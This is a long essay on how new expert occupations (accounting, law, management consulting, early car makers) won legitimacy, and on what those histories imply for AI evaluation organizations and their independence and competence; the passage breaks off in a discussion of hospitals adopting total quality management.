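# How New Expert Fields Win Legitimacy and What That Implies for AI Evaluation Organizations

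## What do legitimacy and professionalization mean, and who evaluates AI systems?

People who depend on experts can rarely check the experts' work. A patient cannot tell a careful diagnosis from a confident mistake, and a shareholder cannot count the stock in a company's warehouses. They rely on signs that are easier to judge, such as a degree, a reputation or a state license. Sociologists have long studied how occupations acquire these signs of trust and how well the signs reflect the quality of the work.

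AI evaluation organizations face this problem as the experts. They test AI systems, or examine the companies that build them, and tell outsiders what they found. Few outsiders can check the findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that much of the evidence is rightly confidential and takes expertise to interpret. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) note in *Going pro?* that even the companies that buy evaluations have little evidence about how good any provider is. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI made a similar complaint at a 2024 workshop, saying that no clear framework showed which outside evaluators deserved trust, or on which subjects (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

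The choice of evaluators has since become a political contest. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House would prefer that the industry find ways to police itself, and that there is competition over whose verdicts will count.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

The contestants want legitimacy, a general belief that an organization's conduct is proper and that its claims deserve acceptance. Most research on the subject starts from Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which put perception at the center of the definition. An organization has legitimacy only as long as its audience grants it. Suchman originally included the perception that an organization's actions are "desirable", but he and a colleague later advised dropping the word because it confused legitimacy with status and reputation. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues,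 2016), a chapter that Suchman co-wrote, defines legitimacy as perceived appropriateness. An evaluator can be legitimate in this sense without being the best liked or most admired in its field.

Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A developer grants it to outside testers when it lets them test a model before release because they find flaws while the flaws are still easy to fix. Moral legitimacy rests on the audience's judgment that the organization does the right thing in the right way. METR, a California nonprofit that tests how far AI models can act on their own, has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). Someone who believes METR's findings for that reason is making a moral judgment about it.

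An organization has cognitive legitimacy when people understand what it is and take it for granted. This kind of legitimacy is harder to notice because people don't question the organization. Deephouse and colleagues illustrate it with an old office saying that no one ever lost a job by buying IBM. No AI evaluator has this legitimacy yet. A large accountancy firm that moves into AI work probably comes closest. A company's board may hire it because such firms do audits, without ever asking whether anyone there has tested a language model.

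Deephouse and colleagues add a fourth kind to these three, regulatory legitimacy, which comes from complying with the law. They also warn against treating the kinds as separate, since one event can contribute to several. Their example is the endurance contests of the early car industry, which advertised the winning makers and also persuaded the public that the automobile was a serious machine. AI benchmarks have a similar dual history. Curi notes that parts of today's evaluation practice grew out of developers' efforts to market new models.

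Most organizations never have to think about their legitimacy. A shopper does not judge the propriety of every food company on the shelf, and a government lacks the resources to do so. Deephouse and colleagues therefore sort organizations into four states: accepted without much thought, judged proper after deliberate review, debated, and illegitimate. AI evaluators are plainly in the debated group, and they face two kinds of challenge that are treated separately in this literature. A performance challenge is a claim that the organization does its job badly. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, made one when he told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so he was also describing his competitors. A value challenge is an objection to what the organization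 stands for. Critics of METR have made this kind by pointing to some of its people's ties to the effective altruism movement and to the AI companies.

Better tests would answer Syphard's criticism but would not satisfy METR's critics. Deephouse and colleagues also expect the debated state to be short-lived, because doubt takes effort and people prefer to settle on a yes or a no. If they are right, people will take some evaluators for granted fairly soon, possibly before anyone has established how good their tests are.

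### Legitimacy, competence and independence

An evaluator is competent if it can find what is there, and independent if it can report what it finds without fear of retaliation from the company it examined. Legitimacy is different from both because it depends on what other people believe about the evaluator.

An AI evaluator can have legitimacy, competence or independence without the other two. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone break into a power company's network. A famous accountancy firm would have legitimacy, but its staff have never attacked a computer and its partners hope for more of the developer's business. Four gifted but unknown security engineers who live off this one contract would have only competence. An association of worried volunteers that takes no company's money would be independent, but it cannot run the test and officials don't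 answer its letters.

Real organizations have some mixture of these qualities, and audiences infer one from another. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan wrote, in a passage that Deephouse and colleagues quote, that legitimacy protects organizations from "immediate sanctions for variations in technical performance". A trusted evaluator can therefore get worse for some time before anyone objects. Official approval does not reliably prevent this, because regulators too may give a prominent organization only a token inspection, in which case their approval reflects the same trust it was supposed to test.

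Competence and independence can also conflict. The people best able to probe a frontier model have often worked for the companies that make such models, or with people who work there. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials defend the evaluators by saying that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do. This is a fair argument about competence, but it doesn't answer the objection about independence.

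### Professionalization and its credentials

Professionalization is the process by which an occupation gains training, credentials, associations, ethical codes and often legal protection. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, think it could make AI assurance more consistent and credible. They use "assurance", a term borrowed from the British government, to cover measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system or organization can be trusted. Their interviewees were more cautious about credentials, and some warned that certifying people might not make the work more effective. Professionalization is a common way to gain legitimacy, but whether it also brings competence and independence depends on what the training teaches and who pays the professionals.

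Four words for official or semi-official approval recur in the debate, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A statement by some body that a person, organization or system meets a stated standard | A certificate that a company manages its AI systems in line with ISO 42001, an international standard |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an organization is competent to audit, test or certify others | Approval of a certification firm by UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body |
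| Registration | An entry on an official list, with or without proof of skill | The registry of AI evaluators that California created by law in 2026 |
| License | Legal permission without which a person or firm may not do the work | A physician's license |

Accreditation assesses the bodies that assess others. Registration may guarantee very little, since a bare list shows the public only who is in business, and any further assurance depends on the rule for inclusion. A license is the strongest form because it bars everyone without one from doing the work. A protected title, such as "chartered accountant", falls between registration and a license. It reserves a name for qualified people but may leave others free to do much of the same work.

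The term "certification" causes the most confusion. Groves and colleagues use it for the competence of individual professionals, while standards bodies also apply it to companies and products. To understand what "certified" means, a reader therefore needs to know who issued the certificate, to whom, and against what standard.

### First, second and third parties

Assessments also differ in how independent the assessor is from the company. In a first-party assessment, the company checks its own products. Its staff know the system better than outsiders could, but they also have the most obvious reason to judge it leniently. At a workshop that Stanford HAI helped convene, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". In a second-party assessment, an outside provider does the work under a contract with the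 company. In a third-party assessment, strictly defined, the reviewer has no contract with the company. Governments appoint such reviewers in some other industries.

Groves and colleagues, whose definitions these are, concede that the line between second and third party is often unclear, and that people call both "independent audits". In frontier AI, much of the most informative work falls near that line. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who share non-public information with outsiders usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Under a strict reading of the definition, an evaluator who signs such a contract is a second party, even if no money changes hands. An evaluator who signs nothing remains a third party but has only the access any customer has. Most evaluators were in that position at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and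 colleagues. Strictly third-party evaluators therefore tend to lack the evidence they need. People ordinarily use "third-party evaluator" more loosely, for any outside body that tests or audits an AI system or its developer.

### Evaluation and audit

"Evaluation" usually means giving a model tasks, recording what it does, and working out what the results show about its abilities or tendencies. "Audit" implies checking something against a standard. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four terms. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI systems or of the organizations that run them. Verification confirms one specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An assessment can involve evaluation, verification, or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines a company's records,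 technologies, activities, and claims so that others can rely on the claims or know that the company meets the applicable standards.

An evaluation can stop at a measurement, such as the finding that a model completed 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. An audit also has to determine whether that result is consistent with the company's safety policy and whether the company did what the policy required.

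Few people follow this usage. Groves and colleagues observe that many use "audit" as a synonym for assurance in general, and their own glossary counts a measurement of a system's accuracy or bias as a "technical audit". Journalists also describe evaluators as auditing. This loose usage matters because the public associates "audit" with accounting. Even financial auditing has what Brundage and colleagues call an expectations gap, in which the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. An AI test called an audit raises the same inflated expectation without a century of accounting standards to support it. Brundage and colleagues held that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist in December 2025, though they counted METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed levels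 of assurance.

### The organizations that do the work

The field is already crowded. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the United Kingdom sell AI assurance goods or services, and that about 80 of them specialize in AI assurance.

Nonprofit research groups such as METR and Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave, do much of the best-known work on frontier models. Governments also run institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Specialist audit firms tend to focus on particular uses of AI rather than frontier models. BABL AI, for example, audits hiring software. Established accountancy and certification firms have also entered the field. PwC sells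 assurance for AI systems, and the Swiss testing company SGS certifies companies against ISO 42001.

Some influential bodies write the rules and leave the auditing to others. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 42001, is the most established. AVERI, the institute led by Miles Brundage, works on how audits of frontier developers should work. Developers can also evaluate each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and in September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's.

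All organizations that examine frontier developers from the inside depend on them for a fee, early access to a model, or at least enough goodwill to be invited again. This exposes them to capture, in which an evaluator's judgment comes to serve the organizations it evaluates instead of the public that relies on it. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed the state's new laws on AI evaluators, says evaluators have told her that they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Her account is secondhand, and she doesn't name any evaluator who softened a finding. But the pressure she describes would affect even an evaluator that had never taken money from the company it was examining.

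## How did earlier occupations become recognized experts?

Sociologists have argued for decades about how doctors, lawyers and accountants gained the standing they have now. The best-known answer is a list of steps.

### A sequence of steps

By the early 1960s, people were calling almost any skilled work "professionalized". In *The Professionalization of Everyone*, the American sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964) complained that the label had come to cover specialization, job tenure, licensing and even the growth of service jobs. He reserved it for occupations with autonomous expertise, where members answer to each other for the quality of their work, and a service ideal, where they put the client's interest before their own. He then studied the histories of 18 American occupations to see how the successful ones had become professions.

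Six of the 18 occupations were established professions: accounting, architecture, civil engineering, dentistry, law and medicine. Librarians, nurses, optometrists, pharmacists, schoolteachers, social workers and veterinarians were still becoming professions, some of them doubtfully. City managers, city planners and hospital administrators were new. Advertising and funeral directing were included as occupations that might never qualify.

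The typical sequence begins when people start doing the work full time. Some of them worry about how badly others do it, so they open a training school. If the school is not already part of a university, it usually joins one within two or three decades, which creates teachers whose careers depend on the subject. Teachers and practitioners form local associations, then a national one. Members argue about what the core of the work is, pass the duller tasks to assistants and compete with neighboring occupations, while older members who learned on the job resent the graduates. They then campaign for a state law to protect the title or the work itself. Finally, they adopt a formal code of ethics, which protects clients and also limits competition between members.

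Two of the established professions show how well the sequence fits.

| Step | Accounting | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | 19th century | Colonial period |
| First training school | Wharton School, 1881 | Litchfield, Connecticut, 1784 |
| First university school | Wharton School, 1881 | Harvard, 1817 |
| First local association | New York, 1882 | Philadelphia, 1802 |
| First national association | 1887 | 1878 |
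| First license law | New York, 1896 | Virginia, 1732 |
| National code of ethics | 1917 | 1908 |

Accounting follows the order closely, but law departs from it, since Virginia was licensing attorneys about half a century before Litchfield had a law school. Medicine also departs from it in places. For example, the American Medical Association adopted a code of ethics in 1847, the year it was founded. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short retrospective on the article, Wilensky (1980) attributed such deviations to power struggles that occur in all occupations. The newer occupations strayed further, tending to announce codes of ethics and national associations before they had much training or technique of their own.

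Wilensky was astonished by how many leaders of professional associations read the article and asked him to solve their status problem. He declined. They had treated a history as a set of instructions, but an occupation can complete the steps without gaining the standing. Funeral directors had a school, a national association, a code of ethics and a first state license law before 1900. If their standing as a profession was still in doubt in 1964, something other than the steps must explain why doctors did better.

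He explained an occupation's authority by the kind of knowledge it uses. He thought this was the most original part of the article, but readers had mostly ignored it. He argued that laymen are familiar with knowledge that is too general and vague, so they see no need for an expert. If knowledge is too narrow and specific, someone can turn it into a routine and hand it to a clerk. The best basis for authority lies between these extremes, where practitioners learn part of the work from books and the rest by practicing under supervision. Few occupations have such knowledge, and he expected very few to reach the authority of medicine or law.

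He also found two weaknesses in occupations that were partway to recognition. Experts who work inside a large organization usually keep their freedom to work as they see fit, but their commitment to serving the public weakens. Experts who look to clients for approval pay less attention to their colleagues, who are often the only people able to judge the work.

### Control of a market

Magali Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) argues that doctors, lawyers and engineers in nineteenth-century England and America had to standardize themselves because buyers could not inspect their advice beforehand or separate it from the person giving it. Once all doctors had been through similar schools and examinations, patients could treat one as roughly equivalent to another and infer something about a doctor's training from the title.

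Standard training also made doctors scarce. An occupation that controls its schools and examinations can limit how many people enter, and with the state's help it can shut out everyone else. Sociologists call this closure. Larson called the whole effort a "professional project", in which an occupation converts one scarce resource, specialized knowledge, into two others, income and social rank. She did not assume that every member planned it. The pattern is clearer in hindsight than it was to a country doctor who wanted to stop the local bonesetter from practicing.

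Her account explains two things that a list of steps does not. A ban on advertising reassures patients that doctors are not tradesmen, but it also protects established doctors from newcomers who would charge less. Engineers had difficult knowledge and good schools, but they never controlled their market as doctors did, because most worked for companies that decided whom to hire.

An alternative to Larson's explanation is that licenses may have helped customers, who found it harder to tell good practitioners from bad ones as medicine and other fields became more specialized. Either explanation would account for license laws, so the details of a law are better evidence than its existence. An examination that tests for what customers need supports the view that licenses helped them, while an exemption for everyone already in business fits Larson's explanation better.

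### Competition over work

In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, the sociologist Andrew Abbott (1986) argued that professions compete for work and that this competition is the determining fact in their history. He thought that following occupations one at a time, as Wilensky and Larson each did, missed this.

Abbott collected lawyers' complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England between 1870 and 1940, and in New York and Pennsylvania between 1910 and 1950. He recorded who the intruders were and what work they had taken. American lawyers' main competitors were corporations, while English lawyers' main competitor was the state. Abbott attributed this difference partly to timing, since giant companies emerged before a large administrative government in the United States and after it in England.

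English solicitors earned their income largely from land transfers, which still took up about 56 percent of the profession's productive time in 1968. A public register of land threatened that income because it would make transfers simpler. In 1897 one solicitor declared, "I regard any approach to the registration of land as a public calamity." American and English lawyers had similar knowledge and ambitions, but they defended different kinds of work because different rivals threatened it, a difference that a list of schools, associations and codes would not have predicted.

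In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott called an occupation's recognized claim to control a kind of work its jurisdiction. He divided expert work into three parts. Diagnosis sorts a client's trouble into a category the expert knows how to handle. Treatment is what the expert does or prescribes. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious. The treatment depends heavily on the diagnosis. For example, a minister who sees heavy drinking as a sin will prescribe repentance, a judge who sees it as an offense will impose a sentence, and a doctor who sees it as a disease will order treatment in a clinic. An occupation that persuades people to accept its diagnosis is therefore much more likely to win the work.

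Experts are hardest to replace when they must use inference to get from a diagnosis to a treatment. If each diagnosis leads directly to a standard treatment, an occupation will lose the work to cheaper people or to machines. But an occupation that treats every case as a unique puzzle has trouble showing that its methods work. Wilensky made a similar point about knowledge that is too narrow or too vague, and this is probably where the two men agree most.

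An occupation has to make its claim to expertise to the public, the legal system and the workplace, and the three may disagree. The public's idea of who does which work changes slowly, and the formal rules made by legislatures and courts last even longer. In the workplace, official boundaries blur as people get the job done. By one estimate, England had about 75,000 managing clerks in 1939, or about five for every solicitor, so a clerk may well have drawn up papers that a client thought were a solicitor's work.

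An occupation can win formal agreements about its work that mean little in the workplace. Between 1937 and 1944, American lawyers reached national agreements with collection agencies, insurance agents, trust companies, real estate agents and accountants about who should do what. Lawyers considered these agreements great achievements, but Abbott found that the other occupations ignored them, at least at the state level, and that the agreements had little to do with what people did at work.

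Few contests end in complete victory. *The System of Professions* describes several kinds of settlement.

| Settlement | Terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One occupation does the work and keeps others out | Lawyers who argue cases in court |
| Subordination | One occupation directs another | Nurses who work under physicians |
| Division of labor | Two occupations take separate parts of a job | Architects and structural engineers |
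| Intellectual jurisdiction | One occupation controls the theory, but others also practice | Psychiatrists, after psychologists and social workers took up psychotherapy |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One occupation may interpret or comment on another's work | Clergy who counsel a doctor's patients |
| Division by client | Several occupations do similar work for different people | Therapists of different professions who see richer and poorer patients |

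If Abbott is right, there is no reason to expect a fixed order of steps. An occupation will seek a law early if a rival is about to get one, and will build up its university research if the rival's science is weak. Abbott tested this in *The Order of Professionalization* (1991), using the local history of American medicine. He found that doctors tended to acquire means of local power before they established local institutions of knowledge, whereas Wilensky's sequence puts schools near the beginning.

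Wilensky's dates record when each step first happened anywhere in the country. New York's accountants got their law in 1896, but some states had none until the 1920s. A table of such dates can therefore show a sequence that accountants in many states did not follow, so it matters to look at one place at a time.

Abbott's approach also has a drawback, because complaints record only open conflicts. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the English solicitors' body, lamented that London merchants had practically stopped taking their disputes to the High Court. They preferred arbitrators, who were quicker and cheaper but who, he said, knew little about law. Abbott found little sign that lawyers ever seriously attacked the arbitrators, so a count of conflicts would miss one of the larger losses of the period. The theory also explains outcomes better than it forecasts them, because forecasting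 requires knowing who the rivals will be.

### When nobody understands the work yet

The occupations Abbott describes mostly compete over problems that people already recognize. In *Fools Rush In?* (1994), Howard Aldrich and Marlene Fiol considered founders who have to explain what their business is before anyone can decide whether to trust it.

Founders in a new industry lack what Aldrich and Fiol call cognitive legitimacy, because few people know what the new activity is, and sociopolitical legitimacy, because officials and opinion leaders have not yet accepted it as right and proper. A new restaurant may fail, but it has neither problem, since bankers know what a restaurant is and the city has a process for licensing one. The first firm in a new industry has to ask investors, employees and customers for trust when it has no record and they have nothing to compare it with.

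Aldrich and Fiol suggest that founders start inside the firm and work outward. Founders can describe the business in familiar language and tell a consistent story about it. They can agree with their competitors on a basic design, because customers may not buy from any of them if the firms disagree about what the product is. They also need established industries to tolerate them, since those industries may otherwise spread doubts about the new product's safety or refuse to deal with them. Eventually, founders can get the subject taught in schools and lobby as a group.

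Much of this is awkward for a founder because agreement on a standard helps competitors as much as the firm that worked for it, and a single disreputable firm can undo the effort for everyone. The article does not test its propositions, so its value depends on whether real industries behaved this way.

### American accounting before 1940

In the early 1890s anyone in New York could claim to be a public accountant. British accountants who had come over to look after British investments were among those who wanted to change this. Britain already had chartered societies of accountants, dating from the 1850s. The British accountants and their American colleagues had formed a national association in 1887, and in 1896 the New York legislature passed the first law to recognize the occupation.

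The law created the title of certified public accountant, or CPA. The state's education authority would examine candidates, who had to be citizens or to have declared their intention to become citizens. It could waive the examination for people who had already practiced for more than a year. Much of this fits Larson's account, but the law protected only the title, so it did not give CPAs a monopoly on accounting work.

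Accountants then gained schools, wider licensing and written standards. New York University opened a school of commerce and accounts in 1900. Other states copied New York's CPA law, and by the mid-1920s every state had one. In 1917 the accountants' national institute adopted rules of conduct. That same year, the Federal Reserve Board published guidance on auditing balance sheets that the institute had prepared, which gave the accountants' own standard a government endorsement.

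Neither the title nor the rules required anyone to hire an accountant. The federal income tax of 1913 brought accountants a great deal of work and a dispute with lawyers over who should handle tax cases. Abbott describes a long and violent history of lawsuits between the two professions, which the national agreement of 1944 was supposed to settle. The decisive change for audits came after the stock market crash of 1929. The New York Stock Exchange announced in 1933 that companies applying for a listing would need an independent audit, and Congress took up a bill to regulate the sale of new securities.

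Part of the question before Congress was whether private or government auditors should do the work. Arthur Carter, the president of New York's society of CPAs, argued before a Senate committee for private auditors. When Senator Alben Barkley asked him, "Who audits you?", Carter replied, "Our conscience."

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold new securities to the public to file financial statements certified by an independent accountant. A 1934 law created the Securities and Exchange Commission, which extended the requirement to the annual reports of listed companies. Companies chose and paid their own auditors, and the profession continued to largely police itself until Congress created a separate audit regulator in 2002.

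Accounting fits Wilensky's sequence better than the other histories told here, but the sequence leaves out a lot. Accountants had completed every step by the time the laws of the 1930s passed, and they gained more from those laws than from any of the steps. Larson's theory explains the title and the examination well enough but has more trouble with the 1933 Act. The Act gave accountants customers who were required to hire them, but it did not give CPAs a monopoly, because it accepted any independent "public or certified" accountant. Abbott best explains how accountants gained those customers, since a rival could have had the work and accountants won it in law, where decisions last longest.

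Auditors became recognized experts before their methods were reliable. In 1938 investigators discovered that more than a fifth of the reported assets of McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, did not exist. Its president had invented warehouses full of stock and customers who owed money. The auditors, from the respected firm Price Waterhouse, had not inspected the stock or written to the customers, because accepted practice required neither. The profession changed its standards the next year, when Congress had already been requiring investors to rely on audits for five years.

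### Car reliability contests, 1895 to 1912

In 1895 car makers, though not a profession, were in the position Aldrich and Fiol describe. According to Maryland Smith Research's *Replication Study Spotlights Seminal 'Social Construction of Reputation' Findings* (2018), people saw the automobile as a dangerous new invention and a plaything of the rich. Buyers could not compare makers' engines, and there were no consumer magazines or rating agencies to do it for them.

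Newspapers and automobile clubs began holding contests. The *Chicago Times-Herald* sponsored the first well-known American one in November 1895. Six vehicles set out through the snow and two finished. The winner, a Duryea, took about ten hours to cover a little over fifty miles. The earliest races essentially tested whether a car would keep going, and makers soon saw their commercial use. "Winning a race or making a record was then the best kind of advertising," Henry Ford recalled in 1922.

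In *The Social Construction of Reputation* (1994), Hayagreeva Rao treated these events as certification contests, in which a victory worked as a credential. He predicted that makers who accumulated victories would be more likely to survive, and that start-ups would benefit more than companies that had moved in from another industry, since an established bicycle maker already had a reputation. He followed American car makers from 1895 to 1912 and found that those with more victories failed less often.

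Goldfarb, Zavyalova and Pillai (2018), in *Did victories in certification contests affect the survival of organizations*, repeated the analysis and again found that carmakers that won contests were more likely to survive, even with additional controls. It is less clear whether the victories helped them survive, because a well-built car is likely both to win races and to keep its maker in business, even if no buyer ever reads the results.

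One rough way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether victories mattered most when uncertainty was greatest, as they should have if they worked by reassuring uninformed buyers. Neither Rao's tests nor those of Goldfarb and colleagues supported this prediction. There is strong evidence that winners survived, so the doubt is mainly about whether they survived because of the credential, for which the evidence is considerably weaker.

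The car contests support Aldrich and Fiol's account more than they support any theory of the professions. Outsiders with no car to sell ran many of them, and the publicity helped the whole industry as well as the winners. Carmakers did not need a license to build cars or a code of ethics to enter a race. But contests suit some kinds of work much better than others. They suited cars because spectators could see which ones had broken down and did not have to trust the judges much.

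### Management consulting

Management consultants could not prove their skill in a contest, because their product is advice, its effects mix with everything else that happens to a company, and the client never learns what would have happened without it. The industry essentially did not exist before the First World War. By 1945 it was well established, although the law had never required anyone to hire a consultant and companies had growing staffs of engineers and managers who could have done the work themselves.

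*Exploiting Institutional Change* (David, Sine and Haveman, 2004) explains the rise of consulting through three founders: Edwin Booz, who set up his Business Research Service in 1914; James McKinsey, who founded his firm in 1926; and Arthur Little, who had run a chemical testing laboratory since 1886. Companies had grown by merger until their own managers could hardly keep track of them, and all three founders told businessmen that an objective outsider could fix this. A 1926 leaflet from Booz offered to solve 25 problems, including "How can I relieve myself of too much detail?"

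Consulting had no science of its own, so each founder borrowed the authority of a field that people already respected. Booz had a master's degree in psychology and used psychological measures to pick out weak executives. Little used chemistry. McKinsey was an accountant who relied mainly on a 30-page questionnaire that applied audit methods to the whole management of a company. He could borrow accounting's authority because accountants had spent the previous thirty years making themselves respectable.

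All three stayed close to the universities that produced this knowledge. McKinsey taught at the University of Chicago until shortly before his death, giving early classes before going to his office. Little had left MIT without a degree because he ran out of money, but he lectured there, helped found its alumni magazine, and moved his firm to Cambridge in 1917 to be near the university. David and colleagues argue that such ties can substitute for evidence of results. For example, a client could see that MIT took Little seriously even if he could not tell whether chemistry had improved his factory.

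They also worked hard to know the right people. McKinsey reportedly spent all his lunches, half his breakfasts and a third of his dinners with influential people, discussing their business problems. Booz befriended the industrialist Sewell Avery, who became a lifelong client and one of the loyal supporters known as the "Booz Marines". When a man like Avery recommended a consultant, other executives had less reason to ask for proof.

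Management consultants then used a professional association to separate themselves from competitors whose methods they rejected. In 1933 Booz and McKinsey helped to found the Association of Consulting Management Engineers, largely because of a competitor, George S. May. May produced sales letters in bulk, paid salesmen on commission to call on small companies, and gave his consultants revenue quotas. The association's code of ethics banned advertising in the media, fees that depended on results, and the poaching of clients or staff from other members. It allowed books, articles and guest lectures, which its founders used to find their own clients.

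Some of May's methods were good for customers. He often promised specific savings, and a client could cancel at any time and owe only for the hours worked. He also sent weekly reports, and work stopped unless the client approved them. The association's firms rejected these terms along with his sales tactics. Rejecting payment by results is defensible, since it tempts a consultant to cut whatever saves money soonest. But the members were rejecting some of the few arrangements that let clients act on their judgment of the work, and offering professional conduct instead.

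David and colleagues add that the founders gained from appearing not to care about money. Little said that a professional man starts to fail once he lets money shape his career. His own firm lost money in 1921, while it was advising large corporations on how to become more profitable, and senior staff tried to get him to give up control.

This history is persuasive, but it comes largely from one book about each founder, and it leaves out founders who courted bankers and professors and still failed. David and colleagues say they use it to build a theory, not to test one. They returned to it in 2013 in *Seizing Opportunity in Emerging Fields*, which compares consulting with mature fields. People who want to change a mature field can use its existing positions and organizations. The founders of consulting had none to use, so they had to bring in ideas, allies and prestige from outside and stress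 how they would benefit society.

This is the strongest support for Aldrich and Fiol in any of these histories. Consulting fits Wilensky's sequence poorly, because consultants gained an association and a code of ethics without a license law or any required training. It fits Larson's theory no better, because the founders tried to set themselves apart from people like May but had no power to keep him out of the market, and he did well in it. In Abbott's terms, consultants won their place with the public and in the workplace but never in law.

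Butler and Collins report in *The Failure of Consulting Professionalism* that Britain's Institute of Management Consultants tried to restrict entry to the occupation, and that other scholars have judged the attempt a failure. As recently as June 2024, the Management Consulting Journal published an article on the occupation's "failed professionalization" and its image problem in the United Kingdom. In *The World's Newest Profession*, a history of the elite American firms, McKenna concedes that consulting may not yet be a recognized profession, though its leading firms have advised the world's largest organizations since the 1920s.

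The lack of a license has not hurt the consulting industry's business. By the end of the twentieth century, its estimated revenues exceeded $100 billion a year, and most of the prestigious firms had left the association that once vouched for them. In a survey reported in 1999, 82 percent of clients said their consultants had disappointed them.

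## Why do new organizations copy established ones, and whom do AI evaluators copy?

Management consultants kept winning business although most of their clients reported disappointment. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, had already suggested that a company may need consultants because they make it look respectable to its own staff and to outsiders, even if it can't justify them by any gain in productivity. They thought this also explained much else about organizations, including why they tend to resemble one another.

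### Structure for the sake of acceptance

Meyer and Rowan doubted the usual explanation that organizations create departments, job titles and written procedures to coordinate complicated work, because researchers who observed organizations from the inside kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. If the official structure did so little to direct the work, organizations must have had some other reason to build it.

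They answered that society supplies ready-made ideas of what a proper organization contains, and that organizations adopt these ideas to be accepted. In one of their examples, a company employs economists whose forecasts may not be read, understood or believed by anyone. The forecasts still make the company's plans look sound to investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can show that they took expert advice. The practice can therefore spread whether or not the forecasts are any good.

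Structures that please outsiders often get in the way of the work. Organizations usually solve this by decoupling, which means keeping the structure on paper while staff work much as before. They then have reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and to describe their aims in ways that nobody can test. Meyer and Rowan noted that hospitals speak of treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore their own cure rates. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments tend to go along with this and accept credentials at face value, because trusting is easier than checking.

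Decoupling need not involve fraud. Staff may believe in the official structure and work hard, outside its rules, to make up for its faults. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse than tightly controlled ones, but they expected more decoupling where outsiders have trouble judging the product. An education, for example, is much harder to judge than a car.

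AI evaluation is closer to education in this respect, and decoupling could happen in two ways. A developer could commission reports from its evaluator that affect no decision, as the company in the example did with its economists. The evaluator could also adopt an auditor's independence policy and report format but test models exactly as before.

### Three pressures toward sameness

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell argued that once a set of organizations has become a recognizable field, people who try to improve their own organizations paradoxically make them more alike. They called this isomorphism and traced it to three kinds of pressure.

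Coercive pressure on an organization comes from governments and from any other organization it depends on. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model will adopt whatever security rules the developer demands. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Someone who starts an evaluation company without knowing what a good report looks like may copy the reports of a better-known one. Normative pressure comes from shared training and professional contacts. If most people in a field learned the work in the same few places, they tend to see the same arrangements as normal.

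The article's hypotheses predict that organizations will be most similar where a few organizations control the resources, where goals are ambiguous and methods uncertain, and where professionals are well organized. AI evaluation meets at least the first two conditions. A handful of developers control access to the most capable models, and experts still disagree about how to test them. The theory therefore predicts that evaluators will become similar early, before anyone knows which of them does the work best.

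Organizations that look alike may still work differently. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum points out that organizations decouple their appearance from their practices when outside expectations conflict with the needs of the work, or when outsiders expect incompatible things. Evaluators may well face incompatible expectations, since the public wants them to publish what they find and developers want them to keep secrets.

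### City governments and hospitals

Reformers in the late nineteenth century wanted American cities to fill jobs by examination instead of letting party bosses hand them out. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, tracked this civil service reform in 167 cities between 1880 and 1935. A few states required their cities to adopt it. All 74 cities in those states did so within 37 years, most of them within ten. Over the same period, 39 percent of the other 93 cities adopted it.

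Where cities had a choice, the early adopters tended to be larger, with more immigrants and more white-collar residents relative to blue-collar ones. The fight over party patronage was sharpest in these cities. In later decades, these characteristics no longer predicted which cities would adopt the reform. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities were solving a problem of their own, while the later ones adopted the reform because people by then expected a proper city to have it.

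That conclusion rests on the absence of a pattern, which is weak evidence. The cities with the most obvious reasons to reform had already done so, and the rest may have had reasons that the data did not capture or may have seen that the reform worked elsewhere. The evidence is stronger that state laws requiring the reform spread it quickly to cities of every kind. But the study recorded only whether a city had adopted the rules, so it can't show whether party bosses went on handing out jobs.

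James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) studied what organizations did with a practice after adopting it. *Customization or Conformity?* covers more than 2,700 American hospitals and their use of total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of errors and waste. The hospitals reported which of the methods they used, so the researchers could measure how closely each program followed the standard pattern.

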